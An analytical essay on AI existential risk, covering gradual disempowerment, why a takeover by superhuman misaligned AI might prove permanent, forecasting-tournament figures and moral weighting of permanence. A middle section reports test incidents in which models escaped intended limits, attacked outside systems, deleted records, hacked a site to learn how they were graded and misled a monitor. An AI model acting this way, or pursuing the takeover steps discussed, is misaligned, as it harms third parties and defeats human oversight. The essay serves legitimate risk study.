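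In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but have less and less say over what the economy produces or how the state behaves. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford food. Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss effectively irreversible, because people would have no work to withhold and AI-run police could stop a revolt before it began.

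Present AI does not meet the argument's main condition, which is that machines outcompete people in almost every role. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of American GDP had stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Even if much wider use of existing models halved that share, people would still do most of the essential physical work and could still stop the country by striking. Iran's monarchy had plenty of oil revenue in 1978, but strikes by oil workers helped to bring it down.

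The process could still begin with present AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams were more efficient but their work reflected human values less faithfully, important decisions could gradually move away from what people want, even while humans still approved them.

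Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would measure how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could take it back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems alone, researchers need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. It also repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call for research on where tipping points lie.

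*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which retraining people and rebuilding lost expertise would cost so much more than using AGI that no institution would find it worthwhile. The paper does not estimate where the threshold is, and the loss may not be permanent even beyond it. Countries at war have spent enormous sums making things they could once buy cheaply abroad, and people who wanted their influence back might likewise pay to retrain people and rebuild expertise.

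If AI never advanced beyond its present level, people could still reverse course for as long as they did essential physical work and could organise. They might have to accept slower services and years of retraining.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for including only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or freedom tend to fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later destroyed threshing machines. Hollywood writers have gone on strike for limits on AI. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Countries also regulate AI differently, so people could lose influence in one country without losing it in all of them.

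This is a strong objection to any claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because the machine-breakers' effect was mostly short-lived and factories kept their looms. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. Resistance might therefore prevent a slow loss of control but also cause the kind of disaster that makes other risks worse.

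### When the term is too broad

Almost anything bad can be called a risk factor. For example, poor schools produce worse voters, who may choose worse leaders, who may start a nuclear war. Ord himself calls the idea "a dangerous observation" because he worries that people will use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, and will neglect specific dangers that few others are trying to prevent. It is also easy to overestimate the probability of a long chain of events, since each added detail lowers the probability while making the story more vivid.

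The remedy is to calculate with Ord's measure. To do this for the claim that "AI is bad for democracy", someone has to name the catastrophe that this makes more likely, estimate by how much, and subtract any good that the same change might do. The claim that AI makes war more likely is easier to quantify. If false warnings from existing systems raised the chance of a great-power war by 1 percentage point, the earlier example would imply an added existential risk of about 1 in 4,400, or about 1 in 9,000 if AI never advanced further.

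## Why losing control to superhuman AI is thought to be permanent

A superhuman misaligned system that controlled the world might notice an attempt to remove it and stop the attempt early. This is the main reason to think that humanity would never regain control. People recovering from a war or a pandemic would have to cope with hunger, cold and disease, but none of these would react to their plans.

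*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As in earlier arms races, a country might be overtaken by its rival, or the race might start a war. The third danger, which is new, is that people lose control of their future to AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and think it would probably end in human extinction.

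### The argument in four premises

The argument for permanence assumes that the system has already taken control, so it concerns *q*, the chance of no recovery, and not the chance of a takeover. It has four premises:

1. The system keeps acting after its first success.
2. It anticipates attempts to regain control and prevents them.
3. It can run and repair itself without people.
4. It does not weaken with age.

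None of the other dangers has all four properties.

| | Keeps acting | Works against recovery | Runs without people | Keeps its strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human virus | While it can reach new hosts | No | No, it needs hosts | Usually not, as survivors become immune |
| Soot from a nuclear war | For about a decade | No | Yes | No, it falls out of the air |
| Human dictatorship | Yes | Yes | No | No, its leaders age and its supporters split |
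| Superhuman misaligned system | Yes | Yes | Yes, if premise 3 is true | Yes, if premise 4 is true |

The premises matter because together they would make recovery less likely every year. If *r*₁ is the chance that people regain control in the first year, *r*₂ the chance in the second, and so on, then:

chance of never regaining control = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × (1 − *r*₃) × …

Suppose people's chance of regaining control is 20 per cent in the first year and halves every year, as the AI system builds more robots and closes off more ways to attack it. The chance that they never regain control is then about 65 per cent. As with a dictatorship, *q* is high only if the yearly chance of losing power keeps falling towards zero, so a low but steady chance would not be enough.

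### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is plausible for most goals. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more resources, continued operation and freedom of action can help a system achieve an objective even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. They add that a capable AI won't necessarily seek power or resist being switched off. A system with a limited goal might achieve it and stop.

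An AI might also look for resources in space instead of on Earth, as some forecasters suggested in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which teams argued about threats to humanity. Everyone now alive could survive this. But if the AI claimed everything beyond the Earth and kept people from leaving, humanity would lose most of its potential, which is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

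For the second premise, Rendall and his co-authors write that superintelligence might be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". The comparison supports disempowerment better than extinction. People have failed for thousands of years to get rid of mice, but mice have no control over what people build on the fields where they live.

Superior planning also doesn't guarantee physical control. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could easily disable a country's nuclear deterrent, because cheap countermeasures might defeat the attempt. If he is right, a takeover is less likely, but his argument is less relevant to what would happen after one, when the system might control the weapons itself.

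The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. RAND listed survival without human maintainers as one of its four requirements for extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's objection implies that a system that ruled people could rely on their labour until it had robots to replace them. Whether the loss became permanent might depend on whether workers could organise a refusal to work before then.

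People might also depend on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss this as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough, along with copies running in many places and the difficulty of detecting a problem in time. If hospitals, water supplies and the police all ran on the same AI, switching it off to free people from its control could kill some of them.

The fourth premise is partly true of any software, since a program doesn't age. But the chips it runs on wear out, so it would weaken without a way to make new ones. The system might also split into rival parts. Some of the tournament's forecasters suggested that AI systems could fight one another for resources, with humans as collateral damage. A war between AIs might give people a chance to regain control, or one side might seek human help, but people would be no freer if one AI simply replaced another.

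Another reason to expect permanence is that a system that seized power from eight billion people, when they had armies and could have switched it off, should find it easier to keep power over a weaker and less organised humanity. Human coups are different because the plotters need supporters, who can turn on them later. This argument is weaker if people gave up power voluntarily. A system that gained control because every ministry found it convenient has not shown that it could win a fight, and its weaknesses might appear only when people tried to take control back.

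*q* can be high even if not all the premises are certain. Suppose a system that had taken control would have a 60 per cent chance of satisfying all four, and that the loss would be permanent 95 per cent of the time if it did and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. *q* is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65 per cent. If the chance of satisfying the premises were only 10 per cent, *q* would be about 28 per cent, close to the top of the range for collapsed civilisations. All these inputs are guesses, but they show why someone who doubts that loss of control would be permanent can still think it unusually hard to undo.

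### Surviving under AI control

Barnett and Scher expect loss of control to end in extinction, but the argument for permanence doesn't require anyone to die. An AI could keep people alive because it needed their labour, because killing them would be more trouble than it was worth, or because it valued them slightly. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die, and humanity would have about a 25 per cent chance of going extinct within 300 years.

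People who lost control to a superhuman AI might still live comfortably, with medicine, entertainment and even elected local councils, so long as their decisions didn't affect what the AI did with the rest of the world. If they could never change this arrangement, they would be permanently disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe. It would resemble lock-in by human rulers, except that the AI wouldn't need a human successor or a loyal army.

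Some people would not call every permanent loss of control to AI a catastrophe. If the system faithfully did what people would want after careful thought, human values would still shape the future even though no human was in charge. But a misaligned system would produce such a future only if its goals happened to overlap with human ones or if it let people correct it, and people who could reliably correct it would not have lost control permanently.

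### Doubts about superintelligence

The argument is weak if nothing close to an all-powerful superintelligence is coming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they criticise the view that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will.

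In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. An AI seeking power might ignore regulations, but it would still have to wait for factories to be built and experiments to finish.

They also see a growing gap in AI performance between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended work where it can't. In their own tests, leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Taking over the world would be an extreme case of open-ended work, with no answer to check against and few chances to practise.

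Kapoor and his co-authors want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) is only one. They call resilience the most neglected, and argue that it must become central because highly capable models will probably remain widely available. Resilience here means society's ability to absorb harm and keep functioning, so more of it would lower *q* directly. Spare power equipment, offline records and people who can run essential services by hand would help after almost any disaster.

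Their case builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay opposes treating AI as something like a separate species. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes several of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep AI under control without aligning it.

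The obstacles that Kapoor and his co-authors describe are a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover but a weaker reason to doubt a permanent one, because a system could gain control over thirty years and still never lose it. A slow takeover helps only if people notice what is happening and use the extra time. Resilience measures such as hidden food stores would protect people equally well from a virus and from soot, but an opponent that could find the stores might destroy them. These measures would therefore help most before control was lost, or against a system well short of superhuman.

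### When present models entered real systems

In summer 2026, several companies found that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. These incidents are the best available evidence of how present AI behaves outside its intended limits and how people regain control of it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target computer, a standard security exercise. It told the model that the exercise had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

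Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

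Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three. It missed a fourth, the January incident with Opus 4.6, and discovered it only in August. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The incident did not become a loss of control, even though nobody noticed it for seven months. Each run ended after about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the model could then no longer use what it had gained to gain more. People could reconstruct events later because the company had kept complete records, and Anthropic found no sign that any model had tried to hide evidence of its actions.

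The models lacked other advantages that would have made them hard to stop. Each one worked alone and did not try to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, so a model had no reason to preserve itself once the exercise was over. None of them had the power stations or robots they would have needed to outlast the company. People could therefore end an incident without having to overcome resistance from the model.

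When Anthropic restarted the research model from earlier points in its run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't, and in similar experiments it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, which reviewed the record and classified the activity as causing no real harm. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour in tests.

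Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even the lower rate would be alarming in a system that could resist correction.

OpenAI's agents came closer to acting together. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of them got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. Some agents used an old wiki to message one another despite restrictions, so present AI is capable of some coordination.

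Kapoor and Narayanan still find it encouraging that the misbehaviour became obvious while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This supports their expectation that danger will grow gradually enough for people to respond. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

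This evidence covers only incidents that somebody detected, so it would miss a model that hid its traces well. The more capable systems that companies have not released may behave differently. But to make a loss of control permanent, an AI would also have to keep running against its developers' wishes and maintain its own hardware, and none of the reported incidents came close to that.

### What the forecasting tournament implies

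The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with results published in 2023, allows a rough comparison between AI and other dangers. In it, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods, estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the human population below 5,000. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a crude estimate of how often a catastrophe would end in extinction.

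The table uses the median forecasts for 2100, from the institute's accounts of the AI forecasts and the nuclear forecasts, and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Danger and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
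| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens, biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Their ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk was about ten times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons, and fourteen times as high as for pathogens. This fits the argument that a misaligned system would pursue survivors, unlike soot or viruses.

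The biorisk experts are an exception, giving a higher ratio for pathogens than the AI experts gave for AI. Only seven of them answered, so one or two different answers might have changed the ratio a great deal. Their survey also included no discussion or written arguments, because the organisers feared that a debate might produce dangerous information. The survey still shows that some specialists don't share the view that an engineered pandemic would almost certainly leave survivors.

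The ratio of two medians can differ from every forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 10 and 20 per cent, and the chance of extinction at 0.9, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Their ratios of extinction to catastrophe are 90, 1 and 5 per cent. But the median chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the median chance of extinction is 0.9 per cent, so the ratio of the medians is 9 per cent.

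The definitions cause a second problem. *q* should include unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment, but the tournament counted only extinction. An AI takeover that killed no one would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction. If an AI took over and the population dwindled to nothing over a century, that could count as extinction but not as a catastrophe, because too few people would die in any five-year period. For AI, the ratio could therefore be far from *q* even if every forecast were perfect.

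The ratio also depends on which forecasters are included. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the ratio for AI was only 5 per cent. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of just five people, it was 8 per cent.

Forecasts for earlier dates are more relevant to present AI. The superforecasters' ratio for AI was 1 per cent by 2030, 4 per cent by 2050 and 18 per cent by 2100. One would expect this rise if the danger of extinction came mainly from systems that did not yet exist. But their ratio for nuclear weapons also rose about ninefold between 2030 and 2100, so part of the increase probably has nothing to do with AI. Some of it may come from the difficulty of judging tiny probabilities.

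A follow-up survey provides clearer evidence. Participants estimated the chance of extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate was 1 per cent, whereas the same group's earlier median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 per cent. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

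Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the groups about equally accurate overall, so their record has not shown which group to trust.

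On AI progress, the experts' forecasts may deserve more weight than the superforecasters'. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to expect superhuman AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but it isn't evidence about whether people could recover from losing control of it.

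### Ord's estimates and newer ones

In 2020, two years before the tournament, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3.3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. His estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. In the tournament, both groups' estimates of the chance of extinction were about five times as high for AI as for nuclear war.

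*q* can't be calculated from Ord's figures alone, because they combine the chance of a disaster with the chance that it proves permanent. Dividing his 10 per cent by the superforecasters' 2.13 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe would give an impossible *q* of about 470 per cent, because he was more worried about AI than they were and also counted permanent losses that kill few people.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" from any cause, not only AI. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave estimates from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent. One person put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, a difference that the tournament's questions could not have revealed.

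The survey's respondents were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, so most had chosen their careers because they already thought the danger was serious. One critic objected that the organisers had favoured people from one circle that represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. The survey is useful evidence of what that community believes, but its median is not a neutral estimate of the risk.

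A broader group of experts gave much lower figures for a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe. They put the chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 0.35 and 5 per cent. The experts and the wording may differ, so the lower figure for 2050 doesn't show that anyone became less worried. The article contrasts these forecasts with a 25 per cent chance of extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei.

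The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions put to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The questions covered catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity, cybercrime, large economies becoming authoritarian, and other harms. To estimate *q*, a forecaster would also have to judge how likely people are to recover from each harm.

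## How much weight permanence should carry

Two people could agree on the probability of every disaster and still disagree about which to prevent first. One might count the people each disaster would kill, while the other might care mostly about whether humanity would recover. Better forecasts could not settle that disagreement, because it is partly about what matters.

### Parfit's comparison

In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. At today's population of 8.3 billion, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and killing everyone would add only 83 million deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he guessed that most people believe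 the opposite. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of human history may still be to come.

Parfit's conclusion depends on the survivors' prospects. If the 99 per cent war had a *q* of 10 per cent, it would destroy a tenth of humanity's expected future, and killing the last 83 million people would destroy the other nine-tenths, which is still nine times as great a loss. Assuming a very long future, Parfit would be wrong only if *q* was above 50 per cent, well beyond the 1 to 30 per cent that is defensible for a collapsed civilisation.

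Parfit was right that most people see a smaller difference between near-extinction and extinction than between peace and near-extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people (Parfit used 99) and one that kills everyone. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23 per cent thought the difference between the second and third was the larger one. This rose to 50 per cent when participants were reminded of the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were given a description of a very long and happy future. The American figures were 19, 39 and 67 per cent.

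Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and neglect the future unless someone mentions it. When the disaster made people infertile instead of killing them, 47 per cent of British participants thought the step from most people to everyone was larger than the step from no one to most people. The effect was weaker in the United States and may have been due to chance. These answers show that many people's moral judgement changes with their expectations of the future, though they don't show who is right.

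Bostrom turned Parfit's argument into a rule for setting priorities. He assumes that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

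10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Nick Bostrom concludes that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually try to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this maxipok and presents it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research institute Forethought, objects that maxipok ignores differences between the futures in which humanity survives. In its main example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent worse for ever. The expected value of the future, as a share of what it could be, is 99 per cent without the government and 95 per cent with it. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government, because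 it removes the extinction risk.

The rule would be safe if every likely future was either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. Bostrom has suggested that good civilisations might all converge on something close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to doubt this. A permanent dictator might learn what is right and not care, and the resulting society could fall anywhere between terrible and excellent. The objection is good, and it means a small permanent harm can matter more than a small chance of extinction. But the harm has to be permanent, and making institutions last for ever probably requires better AI than exists today.

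### A worked ranking

A simple example with invented inputs shows how much difference permanence can make. In the AI case, a superhuman misaligned system takes control. There is a 90 per cent chance that it kills everyone and a 10 per cent chance that people regain control before anyone dies.

| | Pandemic | Loss of control to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 5% | 1% |
| Deaths | 1 billion | 8.3 billion in 90% of cases |
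| Expected deaths among people now alive | 50 million | 75 million |
| *q* | 0.1% | 90% |
| Chance of permanent loss | 0.005% | 0.9% |

Losing control to AI is 1.5 times as bad as the pandemic when measured by expected deaths, and 180 times as bad when measured by the chance of permanent loss. AI ranks first on both measures, but someone dividing a budget would give the pandemic a large share on the first and almost nothing on the second. If losing control to AI were half as likely, the ranking would also depend on the measure. Expected deaths from AI would fall to 37 million, below the pandemic's 50 million, but permanent loss from AI would still be 90 times as likely as from the pandemic.

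The factor of 180 depends heavily on the pandemic's *q*. If *q* were 0.5 per cent, the figure used earlier for pandemics that might destroy industry, the factor would fall to 36. If *q* were 10 per cent, the chance of permanent loss from the pandemic would be 0.5 per cent, and the factor would be only 1.8. Two people who care only about permanence could therefore differ a hundredfold in their estimates of this factor because one is more confident that survivors would rebuild.

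The ranking also depends on the chance of losing control, which would be much lower if AI never advanced beyond its present level. If that chance were below about 1 in 18,000, the pandemic would rank first even on permanence. Nobody has a reliable estimate for existing models, but a chance that low is plausible because they can't maintain their own hardware or hold power without human help.

### The long-term value ratio

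Alexandrie and Eden offer a way to compare disasters that doesn't require knowing how likely they are. They call it the long-term value ratio.

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction removes all present and future lives, so the ratio of the share of all lives lost to the share of present lives lost is 1. If humanity recovers from a smaller disaster, the ratio is below 1, because the share of all lives lost is smaller than the share of present lives lost. The longer humanity lasts after recovering, the closer the ratio gets to zero.

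The pandemic in the example kills 12 per cent of people now alive. If a permanent loss would remove nearly all later lives, a *q* of 0.1 per cent gives a ratio of about 0.1 ÷ 12, or 0.008. A *q* of 10 per cent gives about 0.8, almost as high as for extinction.

Alexandrie and Eden can use the ratio as a guide to spending because they assume that policymakers care only about present lives and have a fixed budget for preventing disasters. Such policymakers would move money between dangers until the last dollar spent on each saved the same number of present lives. A small donation would then save the same number of present lives whichever danger it went to. A donor who also cared about later generations would do best to choose the danger with the highest ratio, because each present life saved there protects the most future lives.

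Preventing extinction would therefore be the best use of the donor's money if humanity always recovered from anything less. But a disaster that kills a share of the population and leaves it permanently smaller by that share also has a ratio of 1, and a disaster followed by lower birth rates can have a ratio above 1. Some of the population models discussed earlier predict such outcomes.

Alexandrie and Eden apply the same reasoning to saving lives today. Distributing bed nets against malaria saves a life for about $5,000. Adding one person's share of the world's capital, about $40,000, would keep wages unchanged, so in their model the population would stay larger forever. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion more, over a thousand times an earlier estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity. They warn against taking the figure literally, because it depends on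 one model of family size holding indefinitely. Still, it shows that if we assume a huge future, extinction isn't the only thing with huge effects.

The assumption about governments is doubtful. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts worldwide spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year at the time of writing, compared with about $3 billion on biosecurity in the United States alone in 2019. Unless biosecurity offered far more opportunities to save lives, policymakers had not balanced their spending as the ratio requires. Spending on a neglected danger with a ratio of 0.5 could then do more good per dollar than spending on a well-funded one with a ratio of 1.

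The ratio also measures only the number of lives. A bloodless, permanent seizure of world power might not reduce that number, now or later, so the ratio could not rank it.

### Thorstad's three corrections

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even if all future lives count equally, common calculations greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk.

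His first correction is that Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of one percentage point applies to the total risk over a billion years, not the risk this century. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million in every century. That is roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the next hundred years. People alive today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk in the roughly ten million centuries that follow.

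He also points out that saving humanity from one danger leaves it exposed to all the rest. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries. In Bostrom's scenario, even a risk of 1 per cent a century cuts the expected number of future lives from 10¹⁶ to 10¹¹. Reducing this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save about 1,000 expected lives instead of 100 million.

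Thorstad applies both corrections to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that reduces the risk of biological extinction by a hundredth. In the most favourable version, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises again to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

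Oddly, people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to value each reduction in risk, because on their view whatever they save will probably not last long. Thorstad suggests that many people in the debate have unknowingly argued for the other side.

The third correction concerns population. MacAskill imagines ten billion people on Earth for another 500 million years, which would mean 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. That figure is based on how many people the planet could support, without accounting for how many children people will choose to have. If birth rates settle where Geruso and Spears assume, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

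Settling space doesn't remove this problem. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and reducing extinction risk beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If settlers take 1,000 years to fill each new planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

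These corrections change the ranking of the pandemic and the AI takeover. The table adds the future lives at stake to the expected present deaths and shows how many times worse the takeover is. It assumes that any permanent loss removes all future lives.

| Future lives at stake | Assumption | AI ÷ pandemic if the pandemic's *q* is 0.1% | AI ÷ pandemic if its *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only people now alive count | 1.5 | 1.5 |
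| 30 billion | Birth rates stay low | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 billion | 10 billion lives and a 20% risk each century | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion lives and a 1% risk each century | 91 | 1.8 |
| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom's estimate | 180 | 1.8 |

The size of the future changes the comparison more than a hundredfold if a pandemic would almost always be recoverable. It hardly matters if the pandemic's *q* is 10 per cent, because both disasters then threaten the future to a similar degree.

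### Replies to Thorstad

The main reply to the first two corrections is that today's high risk may be temporary. Ord and others think humanity is passing through a dangerous period, after which existential risk could fall to a very low level and stay there. On this "time of perils" hypothesis, surviving this century would secure most of the future, and Bostrom's arithmetic would be nearly right. Thorstad agrees that the argument would succeed if the hypothesis were true, but thinks there are good reasons to doubt it.

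For humanity to expect to last ten million more centuries, the risk would have to fall far below 0.1 per cent a century. Even 0.1 per cent would be a remarkable achievement, but at that rate humanity could expect to last only about 1,000 more centuries. Keeping the risk lower than that might take close control over dangerous technology everywhere, which could lead to the kind of permanent authoritarian rule that *Beyond Existential Risk* warns about.

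Much of the dispute depends on how to act on small probabilities. Someone who maximises expected value doesn't need to be confident in the hypothesis, because a 1 in 10 chance that the future holds 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, far more than the 40 billion in the pessimistic case. For them, Thorstad's corrections matter only if they make a very long future extremely unlikely. The corrections matter much more to people who refuse to let small chances of enormous benefits decide everything.

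The usual reply about population decline is that groups with large families will reverse it. Thorstad doubts this for much the same reasons as Geruso and Spears. A stranger reply is that most future minds could be digital. Computers could support far more of them than the Earth could support people, and developers could program them to want to multiply. Thorstad accepts that this would make the future population vast, but notes that it might also lead someone to put the safety of digital populations ahead of that of humans.

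Such a person might not even count human extinction as a permanent loss. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* suggests that if advanced AI drove humans extinct, it would probably be a suitable successor. That is a large assumption, because a misaligned system might not care about anything people value, and nobody knows whether it would have experiences.

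The same essay argues that preventing extinction mostly makes slightly better futures more likely, such as one in which the last person dies a year later. It compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is probably still in the house, not on Mars. The comparison is misleading, because the world has about the same chance of a long future if inspectors stop a deadly virus from leaving a laboratory as it would if the virus had never existed. The argument works better for measures that only delay a disaster.

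Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they also leave out some permanent losses. A world government that could never fall might keep other risks low. Under his second correction, such a government would then be a more serious danger, because people would live under it for longer.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

All of these calculations count the absence of future people as a loss, a premise many people reject. They think it is good to improve people's lives but not to create more happy people, so a person who never exists has missed nothing. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. Extinction is still terrible on these views because it kills everyone alive, but the lost future adds little or nothing to the harm.

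*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates how much preventing extinction would be worth on this basis. When the essay appeared, the world had 7.6 billion people with an average of about 32.5 years left to live, so extinction would have meant losing 247 billion years of life. The author assumes a 1 per cent risk this century and supposes that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth. Each year of life saved would then cost about $9,200 on average, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is better value than much healthcare spending in rich countries but worse than the best global health charities.

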